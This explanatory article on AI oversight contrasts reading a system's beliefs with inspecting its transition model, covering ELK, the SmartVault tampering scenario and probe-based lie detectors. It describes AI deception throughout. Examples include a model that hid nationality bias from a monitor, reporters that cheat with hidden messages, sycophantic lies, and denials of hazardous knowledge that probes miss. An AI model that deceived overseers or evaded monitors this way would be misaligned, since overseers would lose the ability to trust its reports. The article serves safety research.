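# Reading an AI system's beliefs or inspecting its transition model: which one safety oversight needs

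## What is the difference between a system's beliefs and its transition model?

In artificial intelligence, a world model is a system's internal representation of its environment. Researchers use the term for two different things. One is the system's *belief*, which is its picture of the current state of the environment, such as where the robot is, whether a gate is locked, or which files a folder holds. The other is its *transition model*, which takes a state and an action and predicts what will happen next.

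Someone overseeing an AI system may want to inspect its beliefs or its transition model. If a coding assistant wrongly reports that all the tests passed, the overseer needs to know what it believed when it wrote the report to tell whether it lied or made an honest mistake. If a robot is about to lean on a gate, whether it expects the gate to break depends on both its beliefs about the lock and its transition model, so even a perfect reading of those beliefs would not tell the overseer what it expects.

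### One term, two meanings

Researchers have written about the double use of the term "world model". *Understanding World or Predicting Future?* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorts several years of research by whether a world model serves to understand the present state of the world or to predict its future. This division does not quite match the one an overseer would draw between beliefs and transition models. The paper puts model-based reinforcement learning on the side of understanding, yet it describes the key task there as learning how states change under actions, which means learning a transition model.

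*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, makes the same distinction and adds that the two kinds of model fail in different ways. A system that infers a compact and useful description of the current state may still generate poor images of the future. A video generator may produce very realistic futures but be useless for control because it fails to track hidden facts or what an intervention would change. The team holds that understanding should come first and that prediction should support it.

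Some authors use "world model" to mean only the beliefs. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) count a network as having a world model if some simple function of its internal numbers recovers a simple description of the world that produced its input. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner's network turns camera images into motor commands, and the robot's position on a floor plan can be computed from the network's internal numbers. The definition doesn't require the network to simulate the results of an action, which they leave to future work. They note that the networks David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber made famous as "world models" in 2018 do not necessarily contain one in this sense.

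In *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, Oh (2026) describes the traditional meaning of "world model" as an explicit model of how the environment changes, which an agent can run forward to compare courses of action. The looser meaning is an internal representation with no standalone predictor. Two careful researchers can therefore both report a world model inside a network and have found quite different things.

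### The vocabulary of agents

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, which normally stay fixed afterward. For each new input, the network computes a new set of internal numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier or regression that a researcher trains to recover a chosen fact from those activations, such as whether the gate in a camera image is locked. Researchers keep probes simple, often linear, because a very complex probe's success is little evidence of what the network itself has computed, as Li and colleagues explain. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that an accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the network relies on it.

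An agent is a system that takes actions. Its policy is the rule that maps the task, and everything the agent has observed and done so far, to the next action or to a probability for each possible action. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns its policy by trial and error, using a number called the reward that scores how well it is doing. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, follows the usual division into model-based and model-free agents. A model-based agent learns or is given a transition model and uses it to plan or to improve its policy. A model-free agent learns directly from experience, without any part dedicated to predicting the next state. "Model-free" describes only what the engineers built, so such an agent may still develop something like a model during training. Li and colleagues cite work on navigation agents that were trained without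 a model but whose activations contained something like a map.

A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). A language agent is a language model that acts, for example by running commands or using a web browser.

A rollout is the sequence of states that comes from applying a transition model repeatedly, with each predicted state as the starting point for the next prediction. Oh keeps the word "trajectory" for what happens in the real environment, which is useful because a rollout can be wrong. A plan is the actions the agent is set to take. An agent may compute rollouts for a hundred courses of action and plan only one of them, so a harmful future among its rollouts doesn't prove that its plan is harmful.

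### How a belief changes

The standard mathematical framework for acting on incomplete information is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) gave it the form that most of the field now uses. The world is in some state s, which the agent cannot see. The agent takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a), where T is the transition model. The agent then receives an observation o, with probability O(o | s′, a), and a reward that depends on the state and the action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action.

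Since the agent cannot see the state, it keeps a belief b(s), a probability for every state the world might be in. It needs the full set of probabilities because an agent that is lost should ask for directions or look for a landmark, and a single best guess about where it is would not reveal that it is lost. If the agent has computed the belief properly, nothing else in its past adds any information about the present state, which matters to anyone who wants to read the belief.

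After taking action a and observing o, the agent replaces its old belief b with a new one, b′:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The agent calculates the right-hand side for every s′, then scales the results so that they add up to 1. Zhu calls the two stages of the calculation the prediction step and the update step. In the prediction step, the agent computes the sum on the right by considering where the action would lead from each state the world might have been in, weighted by its old belief in that state. In the update step, it multiplies the sum by the factor O to account for what it observed.

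The sum is the agent's *action-conditional belief*, or what it expects to be true if it takes action a. The agent can compute it from its belief b and transition model T without taking any action.

The formula also shows that the belief update uses T. The belief b is a list of probabilities about the present, while T is a function from states and actions to next states, but an error in T will carry into b. Kaelbling and her co-authors illustrate the update with an agent that stands somewhere in a row of four squares. The third square is the goal, and the other three look alike. At the start, the agent gives each plain square a probability of one third. A move east works with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent west, and an agent that runs into a wall stays put. The agent moves east and does not see the goal, so its belief over the four squares becomes 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. It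 moves east again and still does not see the goal, and its belief becomes 0.10, 0.164, 0 and 0.736.

A second agent has the same starting belief, makes the same two moves and gets the same observations, but in its transition model moves never fail. After the first move, its belief is 0, 0.5, 0 and 0.5. After the second, it is certain that it is in the last square. The whole difference between the two agents' beliefs comes from T. An overseer who finds a false belief in a system therefore can't immediately assume that bad sensors caused it, because the system may have observed correctly but reasoned from a wrong model of what its actions do.

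To choose actions, a POMDP agent scores each belief by the reward it would expect on average if that belief were right. The same paper acknowledges that this looks odd, since the agent appears to earn reward merely for believing that it is in good states. It answers that the belief comes from a correct T and a correct O, so its probabilities are the true ones. That answer works for a textbook agent, but a network that has learned its own stand-ins for T and O has no such guarantee, and it may choose actions that look good only under its own mistaken beliefs.

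### The robot and the gate

Suppose a robot wants to go through a gate but does not know whether it is locked. It assigns each possibility a probability of 0.5. A lamp beside the gate shows green with probability 0.9 if the gate is unlocked and 0.2 if it is locked. The robot looks and sees that the lamp is green.

Looking does not change the gate, so the transition model leaves each state as it was in this step, and only the observation changes the probabilities. "Unlocked" gets 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and "locked" gets 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. Scaled to add up to 1, these become 0.818 and 0.182.

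In the robot's transition model, pushing a locked gate breaks it with probability 0.4, and pushing an unlocked gate opens it without damage. The robot believes the gate is locked with probability 0.182, so it predicts that pushing will break the gate with probability 0.182 × 0.4, or about 0.073. This prediction is an action-conditional belief. The table compares this robot, A, with three others.

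| Robot | Belief that the gate is locked | Chance of breaking a locked gate by pushing, in its transition model | Predicted chance of breakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.182 | 0.4 | 0.073 |
| B | 0.182 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.091 | 0.073 |

A system's beliefs and its transition model are separate, and neither determines the other. Robot B has the same belief about the lock as Robot A, so a probe that recovered that belief would return the same number for both. Yet B expects no damage, because in its transition model, locked gates never break. Robot C has A's transition model but a different belief about the lock. An engineer who tested only their predictors would find no difference, even though C expects breakage more than four times as often as A does.

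Robot D predicts the same risk from pushing as A does, but its beliefs and its transition model both differ from A's. An overseer who could read only the final prediction would think the two robots were the same. If A has both parts right, then D has two errors that happen to cancel on this question but won't on the next. D may well fetch a key that it most likely doesn't need. So a readable prediction about consequences is valuable, but an overseer can't tell from it which part to repair.

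Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested the difference between a system's beliefs and its transition model in a working controller. The task was CartPole, a simulation in which the controller slides a cart back and forth to swing a pole upright. They let the controller plan with the true physics, then added more and more noise to the transitions while keeping the description of the current state exact. Probes for the state kept a perfect score throughout, but the reward fell. The perfect score was built into the set-up because the researchers gave the controller the exact state. The experiment therefore shows only that a probe on the state can score perfectly while the predictions behind the agent's actions get worse.

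So far none of the four robots has a reason to act, because that also requires a preference over outcomes. Suppose that for robot A, getting through the gate is worth 1, a broken gate is worth −C, and waiting is worth 0. Pushing then has an expected value of 0.818 − 0.073C, which is positive when C is below about 11. Robot A therefore pushes if C is 5 and waits if C is 20, with the same belief and transition model in both cases. A robot that wanted the gate broken might also share them, and an overseer who had read both without error would have no warning.

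In a real system, even a belief and a preference together may not determine the action. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, describe an agent's decision in terms of a belief about the current state, a preference structure over possible outcomes, and a decision mechanism that turns the two into an action. They list the mechanism separately because it can fail by itself. An agent may hold an accurate belief and a sensible preference and still take an action that follows from neither. This can't happen in the POMDP, because the optimal policy is by definition the best use of the belief, but whether it happens in a given trained network is an open question.

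### Where the two parts sit

On paper b and T are separate symbols. Whether they are separate inside a machine depends on how people built it.

In many model-based agents, the transition model is a component with known inputs and outputs. Oh describes a common design with four learned parts. An encoder compresses each observation into a latent state, a short list of numbers that represents the situation. A recurrent part carries information forward from earlier steps, a dynamics part predicts the next latent state, and a decoder turns latent states back into observations. Li and colleagues write that there is "no mystery involved" about where the transition model is, because the designers put it there. An engineer can give it a chosen state and action and record the output, thousands of times if necessary, without letting the agent act.

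The latent state, however, is a list of unlabelled numbers. To learn that the predictor forecasts a broken gate, someone first has to find out which pattern of numbers stands for a broken gate, usually with the decoder or a probe. Inspecting a transition model therefore often requires a belief readout.

Even a modular design does not always keep the belief in one module. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes the architecture that LeCun proposed that year, in which a perception module estimates the current state of the world. The world-model module fills in whatever perception missed and predicts future states. A short-term memory keeps track of both current and predicted states. Two modules therefore produce the belief, and a third stores it with the predictions, even though an overseer would want to tell the two apart.

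In a language model, belief, prediction and policy share one network, and Zhu explains how this happens. Suppose an agent's history is written out as text: the task, an observation, an action, the next observation, and so on. A network that learns to continue such text has to learn both which action to expect next, which is a policy, and which observation follows an action, which serves as a transition model. Both are learned from the same objective and use the same weights, and the position in the text determines which one applies. Zhu cautions that predicting plausible text does not guarantee accurate predictions about actions, especially for unfamiliar interventions or over long stretches of time.

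Researchers have found beliefs in the strict mathematical sense in such networks. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) used 40 hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes that move between unseen states and emit a letter at each step. They gave six open language models sequences of 20,000 letters from these processes and computed the correct probability of each unseen state at each point, using the same kind of update as above. Linear probes recovered those probabilities from the language models' activations. At the best layer, the fit ranged from 0.83 to 0.99 across processes and models, where 1 is perfect, while control probes for shuffled beliefs scored close to zero.

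The language models in that experiment took no actions, so the result concerns belief and doesn't show whether a language model foresees the effects of what it does. The researchers designed 30 of the 40 processes for the study, so the models are unlikely to have seen those in training. Updating a belief correctly requires the transition probabilities or equivalent information, which the models must have inferred largely from the letters in the prompt. That information would then also be in the activations, mixed in with the belief, and the probes could find the belief without locating it. In a model-based agent, the belief changes from moment to moment while the transition model stays fixed in the weights, but a language model may construct part of its transition model as it processes the prompt.

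Engineers can restore the boundary between beliefs and transition model by adding a separate simulator. Zhu lists several web agents, including WebDreamer, that use one to predict what an action will do before taking it. An overseer can query the simulator on its own, much as they would query the dynamics model of a model-based agent. But if the simulator is a language model, its representation of the current page and its model of what a click will change again share one set of weights.

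## Which oversight questions need a belief, and which need a predicted consequence?

An overseer usually starts with a practical question, such as whether an AI system is lying or is about to break something. Some of these questions concern only what the system believes about the present or the past, while others concern what it expects its actions to cause. Even a perfect reading of both is not enough to catch accidents the system does not foresee.

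### Lying

*Lying and Deception* gives the standard philosophical definition of lying as saying something you believe to be false with the intent to deceive. Several philosophers deny that the intent is necessary. The most common definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) requires the speaker to state something they believe to be false, so merely leaving something out is not lying.

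Researchers who build lie detectors often don't require an intention to deceive either. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) look for "knowing falsehoods", statements that a language model believes to be false, whatever its reasons for making them. If a coding assistant believes that the tests failed but reports that they passed, its report is a knowing falsehood even if the tests did pass.

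Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three grounds for attributing a belief to a model. The conversation may contain clear evidence for the belief, such as the output of a tool. The model may state the fact once someone removes a pressure or incentive from the prompt. Or the model may have done well in training that required learning the fact. A reader of the transcript can spot a falsehood only when the evidence is in the conversation. In one of their experiments, two models deny having the same hidden goal, and only one is lying. The transcripts have the same structure, but a probe on the models' activations could usually tell the lie from the true denial.

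*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) infers a model's beliefs from its answers to neutral questions. It asks the model the same question three times, then asks two more about related details. It counts the belief as firmly held only if all the answers agree, and it does not count the model as lying if there is no consistent belief. This method relies on what the model says when nothing pushes it to lie, so it is not a belief readout. It would not detect a model that also lied consistently under the neutral prompt.

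Overseers may also see lies where there are none. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, found that a prompt can appear to change what a model believes. If the belief does change, a model that contradicts itself between two prompts may have been honest both times.

A statement and a contrary belief are enough for a lie, even if the belief is about the future. For example, an agent is lying if it assures a user that a command will delete nothing but expects it to wipe a folder. Here the belief is action-conditional, since it is about what will happen if the command is run.

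### Deception

An AI system can deceive without saying anything false. For example, a coding assistant might run only the tests it expects to pass and then truthfully report that every test it ran passed. A detector of statements the system believes are false is not designed to catch this.

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They use examples to distinguish it from simpler kinds. A stick insect misleads predators just by its shape. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it into the garden, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make the opponent think. To find out which kind of deceiver the dog is, they suggest watching whether it keeps whining when the owner is clearly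 sceptical. If it does, it is probably acting out of habit.

A mathematical version of this idea comes from causal games, which are diagrams of how the players' decisions and chance events affect one another and the players' rewards. In Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, an agent S deceives a target T about a proposition if three conditions hold:

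- S intentionally causes T's decision.
- T has a false belief about the proposition.
- S does not believe the proposition.

Belief and intention are both defined here by behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the proposition is false. An agent intends an outcome if it chooses a policy to bring about that outcome, and so would be willing to switch to another policy if the outcome were guaranteed anyway.

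Their example is a war game. The signaller S is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only S knows which. S either defends or retreats, and T sees the move before deciding whether to attack. T wants to attack only a weak opponent. S gets 2 points if T does not attack, plus 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak. In equilibrium, S always defends, and T attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak S gets 2 points by defending but would get only 1 by retreating, because T would attack.

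When a weak S defends, T acts exactly as it would if it had seen that S was strong, so T has a false belief. S knows it is weak. To test for intention, suppose T's decision were fixed at "do not attack". A weak S would then retreat and get 3 points. It defends only because defending stops the attack, so it is deceiving T.

The test for intention therefore depends on what S expects T to do after each move, as well as on S's belief about its own strength. That expectation is an action-conditional belief about another agent. A weak signaller that always defended out of habit would hold the same belief about its strength, make the same move and mislead T just as badly. But it would still defend if T's decision were fixed, so it would not be deceiving T in this sense.

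The definitions refer only to behaviour, so an overseer could in principle apply them without looking inside the agent, by changing the game and seeing whether the agent changes its policy. Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that does this for every possible setting of two very small games, but they warn that the method may become intractable in realistic ones. Reading the agent's prediction about its target would be another way to learn the same fact. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) lists the abilities that strategic deception requires, including choosing actions by their expected consequences and representing how others' beliefs might be influenced.

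*AI Deception*, a survey by Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), defines deception without reference to intention. Under its definition, a signal from an AI system is deceptive if the receiver forms a belief that conflicts with the system's own, acts rationally on that belief, and thereby benefits or might benefit the system. An overseer applying this definition needs to know what the system's signals cause, which experiments can measure, but not what the system predicted. The survey proposes checking whether a signal becomes more likely as its benefit to the system increases, whether it recurs in similar situations, and whether it changes what the receiver does. The definition still refers to the system's own belief, so it does not eliminate the need for belief readout.

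Smith and colleagues discuss a case in which researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model to summarise loan applications for another copy of itself, which made the decisions. The training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups in more critical language, and the monitor missed it. This probably counts as deception under the functional definition, but it is unclear whether it meets the strategic one, because the model may have learned only a reflex to write harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues think a reflex is more likely because the training was so narrow.

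The functional definition is enough for an auditor who wants to know whether the lending process hides a bias. Someone about to install a better monitor also needs to know whether the hiding is a reflex or depends on predicting how monitors react. A reflex will probably stay the same, so the new monitor can be built to catch it, but a model that predicts how monitors react may find a way around the new one.

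### The SmartVault

The best-known argument for reading an AI system's beliefs is about sensor tampering. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical building called the SmartVault that protects a diamond. The building has so many sensors and actuators that people cannot operate it themselves, so an AI does.

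They describe this AI as model-based reinforcement learning. A predictor takes the camera images so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. A search procedure tries many action sequences and picks one whose predicted video looks good to people. Many of the sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might swap the diamond for a fake, or make the camera show an intact diamond whatever happens in the room. The search might choose that sequence because its predicted video would look fine, even if no part of the system wants to deceive anyone.

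Extra cameras would help, but a capable enough search might find a way to fool those too. The proposal instead relies on information already in the predictor. To predict correctly that the camera will go on showing a diamond after a theft, the predictor must in some form have represented the tampering. Getting a system to reveal such facts is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. Christiano and colleagues add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer correctly in cases they can't judge.

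Two very different reporters would do equally well in training. Suppose the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, while people think in terms of where the diamond is. The *direct translator* finds the diamond among the predictor's points and reports its location. The *human simulator* takes only the video and the actions from the predictor and infers what a person would conclude from them. People could tell what had happened in every training case, so the two reporters give the same answers. They differ only when the AI finds a form of tampering that people can't detect, in which case the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe. If people mislabel some training cases, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces their mistakes.

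The report considers many possible remedies and looks for a situation in which each would fail. One remedy is to penalise the reporter for reading late results. The predictor has to compute where the diamond is before it can compute what the camera will show, so the penalty should favour the direct translator. This could fail if a thief rigs the camera first and takes the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor can compute that people will believe the diamond is safe before it can compute whether the thief will take it. A reporter that learned to answer as early as possible could stop there and say the diamond is safe when the thief will in fact take it.

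Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since proved a general result in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer truthful if it matches the real environment, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the agent's own model of the environment. If the people or programs that grade the answers make mistakes that an agent can learn, then every agent that performs optimally under all conditions will give the answers the graders believe rather than honest ones. Even if the grading is perfect during training, a training method that doesn't discriminate between equally capable agents may still produce one that imitates the graders, as long as they would make mistakes somewhere outside training.

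The theorem covers training that depends only on what the agent does. It does not rule out methods that look at the agent's internal activity, which is a reason to try belief readout but not evidence that it will work. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) proposes changing the training data instead. He would write verified facts in one syntax and people's claims in another, so that an overseer could ask for a fact without getting a prediction of what someone would say. Bengio accepts that such a system might withhold knowledge, but argues that people could trust its confident answers.

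### What the reporter reads

Friedl and colleagues describe ELK as the problem of training an AI agent to report its beliefs honestly. In the SmartVault, however, the search covers actions the AI has not taken. When people ask whether the diamond is in the room, they are asking whether it will be there if the AI carries out a particular plan.

An appendix to the 2021 report makes this explicit. It writes *before* for the camera images so far, *action* for the AI's actions, *after* for the images that follow, and z for the latent state. The model learns three probability distributions:

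- p(z | before, action), what it expects to happen
- p(z | before, action, after), what it thinks happened once it has seen the result
- p(after | z), what the camera will show if z is the case

The distribution without *after* corresponds to the prediction step of the belief update in the previous section, and the one with *after* corresponds to the belief once the update is complete. Training brings the two distributions closer and makes the images that followed more probable.

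People train the reporter on latent states from the distribution conditioned on *after*, because they label each case once they have seen the outcome. A plan that the AI has not carried out has no *after* yet, so the reporter has to work from p(z | before, action), which is an action-conditional belief. The most famous case for belief readout therefore depends on a transition model.

Even a perfect reporter can't reveal what the predictor hasn't learned. Suppose that one of the vault's actuators would crush the diamond, but the predictor has never learned this. Its latent state for that action would represent the diamond as intact, and the direct translator would report that. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge in passing that if a person thinks of a trick that also fools the predictor, the direct translator will give the wrong answer.

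The formal theory has a related gap. In the framework that Friedl and colleagues use, an agent's subjective model includes what it thinks causes what, and its honest answers depend on this. But the theory covers only questions about the values of variables, such as where the diamond is, and leaves questions about causal structure to future work. An overseer could get an honest answer about where the diamond will be without being able to ask how the agent thinks the actuator works.

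### Representations that are not beliefs

Even if training produced a reporter that translates, the reporter would still have to find the right thing to translate, since a network may represent many claims that it doesn't believe. A network protecting a diamond might track what a thief thinks is happening, what a guard thinks, and what a very well-informed observer would conclude from the same sensors. If the observer's view matched the network's almost every time during training, a reporter that had learned to read the observer's view would score well, then fail when the two differed. A reporter could fail in the same way if the network's view combined the views of several specialised parts, and the reporter had learned to read one part that was usually right.

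This problem makes deception especially hard to detect. A system that deceives strategically must represent what its target believes or will believe. It may therefore contain both its own version of a fact and the false version it is trying to get the target to believe. A method that finds the false version would report the lie as the system's belief.

The 2021 report offers some informal signs that a model knows a fact. A feature of the model's computation should track the fact reliably, and that feature should improve the model's predictions. These signs help, but the model's representation of the thief's beliefs might show them too, because a well-informed thief is usually right and anticipating the thief improves predictions.

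Another difficulty is that a network probably doesn't store everything it believes. It might store the diamond's position at two different times without storing the fact that the diamond has moved. The reporter would have to infer that, which it can do safely. But if the reporter infers from the alarm's silence that nobody has come in, it may be adding a conclusion that the network doesn't share. It is hard to tell these two kinds of inference apart when nobody understands the network's representations well.

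One proposal would use the reporter to make changes to the predictor and see whether the results made sense. It came from Abram Demski, in a contest for which the Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes. According to Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, the procedure runs as follows:

1. A person or a random process chooses a counterfactual, such as "the diamond is gone", for a case in which the diamond is in place.
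2. A search finds the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give that answer.
3. The predictor recomputes everything that depends on the change.
4. The reporter answers other questions about the new state, and a person judges whether the answers are plausible.

The advantage is that the person specified a fact about the new situation in advance, so they know it is true however complicated the situation is. They could ask for a state in which the diamond is gone but the video is the same. A reporter that only simulates someone watching the video would answer that the diamond is still there, and the person would know this was wrong. The test also relies on the predictor's transition model, which works out the consequences of the change. If that model is faulty, an honest reporter may give implausible answers and be penalised for them.

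The Alignment Research Center found two ways for the proposal to fail. Each of the reporter's answers may depend on many scattered parts of the predictor, so that no clean edit changes one fact and leaves the rest alone. Or the reporter may learn to cheat by checking one spot in the predictor's state. It would simulate a human unless that spot had changed, in which case it would decode the change as a message describing the counterfactual and answer as a person who knew about it would. Writing a short message takes a smaller edit than removing a diamond from a consistent picture of the world, so the search for the smallest change would select the message.

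Adding random noise might wipe out the message, but the reporter could store copies in many places, and the noise might disturb the direct translator more. One reporter could also make the change while another answered the questions, but this would work only if the two had not arrived at the same code. People constructed all of these worst-case failures by argument. They are good reasons not to treat the proposal as a guarantee, but they are weak evidence of how often a real network would cheat this way.

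### Planned harm and unforeseen accidents

To find out whether a system is planning harm, an overseer needs to know which actions it is set to take and what it expects them to cause. In the SmartVault, a simple search procedure gives each candidate plan to the predictor, so it is easy to match each plan to its predicted consequences. A planner that had learned how to find good plans would be harder to oversee. It might choose a plan for reasons not represented in the predictor, and a reporter attached to the predictor could then answer every question honestly and still miss the danger.

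The overseer also needs a probability. Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as one that gives the single most probable value. Robot C in the previous section expects a push to break the gate with probability 0.32, so it can honestly answer no when asked whether the gate will break. An overseer who relied on that answer would allow the push, even if their rule was to stop any action with more than a one in ten chance of damage.

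Expecting harm is different from aiming at it, and the test for intention from causal games can distinguish the two. If the gate were going to break whatever the robot did, a robot that wanted to get to the other side would still have a reason to push it, but one that wanted the gate broken would not. Both robots may have predicted the same damage. To prevent the damage, the overseer needs only the plan and the prediction. The robot's aim matters more for deciding whether to trust it with another gate.

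When a system does not foresee an accident, there may be no sign of it in either the system's belief or its prediction. Robot B is right about how likely the gate is to be locked, but in its transition model locked gates never break. An overseer could read its belief, prediction and plan correctly and find no warning in any of them. The overseer would find the error only by comparing the transition model with how real gates behave.

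The mistake can also lie in the belief. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a weather-reporting AI whose wind gauge is stuck at zero. If the AI knows about the fault, it can estimate the wind from its other measurements, but if it doesn't, it may honestly report that the air is still. Someone with a working gauge could read out that belief and see at once that it was wrong. For Robot B, checking the lock again would reveal nothing, so someone would have to compare what the robot predicts pushing will do with what it actually does.

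| Oversight question | What to read in the system | What else the overseer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Is it lying about the present or the past? | Its belief about the matter | Its statement |
| Is it lying about what an action will do? | Its action-conditional belief | Its statement |
| Is it deceiving someone, by the functional definition? | Its belief about the matter | The receiver's belief and action, and whether the system benefits |
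| Is it deceiving someone intentionally? | Its belief about the matter, its prediction of the target's reaction, and whether that reaction is its reason for acting | The target's belief |
| Has someone already tampered with a sensor? | Its belief about the sensor and the scene | An independent check, in case the system is fooled too |
| Would this plan tamper with a sensor? | Its action-conditional belief about the sensor and the scene | The proposed plan |
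| Is it planning harm? | Its plan, and the probability of harm that it predicts from the plan | A standard for what counts as harm |
| Is it about to cause an accident it does not foresee? | Its belief, its transition model and its plan | The true state of the world and the real effects of its actions |

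## How reliably can a language model's beliefs be read from its activations?

Researchers can usually train a probe that separates a language model's lies from its honest answers almost perfectly, if they train and test it on the same kind of lie. On another kind, the same probe may do no better than chance, or may consistently label lies as honest and honest answers as lies. This usually happens because the probe learned to detect something else that accompanied lying in the training examples, such as obeying a certain instruction.

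### How to build a lie detector

Most of these detectors are linear probes, and researchers build them in roughly five steps:

1. They write pairs of examples that differ in honesty. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, used two system prompts (a system prompt is the standing instructions that come before a conversation). One told the model to pretend to be an honest person, the other a deceptive one. They then inserted the same factual sentence, such as one about blue whales, as the model's reply to both.
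2. They run the examples through the model and record its activations at chosen layers and tokens. Natarajan and colleagues used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and averaged over every token of the reply except the last five. Without its ending the sentence is not yet true or false, so the probe has to rely on the effect of the prompt.
3. They fit a logistic regression that predicts from the activations whether an example is honest or deceptive.
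4. They choose a threshold above which the detector raises an alarm. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, set it so that a probe would flag 1% of answers to everyday requests.
5. They test the probe on lies unlike those in its training examples, preferably ones that a model has written itself.

If h is the list of recorded activations, the logistic regression has the form

P(lie | h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

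The list w contains one weight for each activation, b is a constant, and σ turns any number into a probability. Fitting adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. We can picture w as a direction in the space of possible activations. The probe measures only how far h lies along that direction, so running it takes almost no computation.

The usual measure of success is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. Suppose two lies score 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest answers score 0.6 and 0.1. The lie scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value near 0 means the honest answer scores higher in almost every pair.

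A probe with a high AUROC can still be a poor alarm, because the AUROC does not depend on a threshold and an overseer has to choose one. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that ranked one set of lies well but flagged none of them at the standard threshold. Thresholds are also easy to get wrong. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research reported in 2025 that their probe caught at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and after they corrected it, the share of lies caught fell to 73.2%.

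The method builds on earlier work on truth. In 2022 Burns and colleagues searched for a truth direction without labels, using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on labelled true and false statements in 2023, but it misclassified the negations of its training statements. Marks and Tegmark then found that simple true and false statements separate along a roughly straight line in the activations. In 2024 Bürger and colleagues added negated statements to the training data so that a probe would detect falsehood rather than the word "not".

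### One probe, many kinds of lie

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But the probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model gave up its earlier answer because a user who claimed expertise preferred a different one.

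The probes did equally badly when the prompt asked for dishonest statements. In those cases, the researchers labeled a true statement as the lie because it broke the user's expectation. A probe that tracks factual truth should disagree with those labels, so the failure partly reflects the choice of label. When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the kinds of lie together, it did well on each kind. A general direction therefore exists, but finding it requires examples of every kind of lie, which an overseer may not have.

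Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes to see which design choices matter. The choice of prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variation in scores, while the layer and the set of facts each explained less than 3%. They then wrote prompts for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, and tested the probes on ten datasets. Probes using the standard prompts had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on separate data, reached 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset after seeing the test results raised the average to 0.797.

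The largest gain came on questions where an assigned role pressured the model to lie about a fact it knew. The standard probe scored 0.374 on these questions, while one trained on lying under pressure scored 0.697. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that organisations should decide which kinds of deception worry them and train a probe for each. However, on newly generated examples of the 16 kinds of lie, the matching probe ranked in the top three for only eight.

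The hardest case comes from Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025), a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers from four open models. In one of its seven datasets, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question about biology or computer security, even though it has already shown that it can answer it. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained five types of probe on other lies and applied them to these denials from Mistral Small 3.1. All five scored between 0.12 and 0.19, including those that could combine activations in more complex ways. But the activations did contain the information, since a probe trained on half of this dataset, using activations from a follow-up question, scored about 0.95 on the other half.

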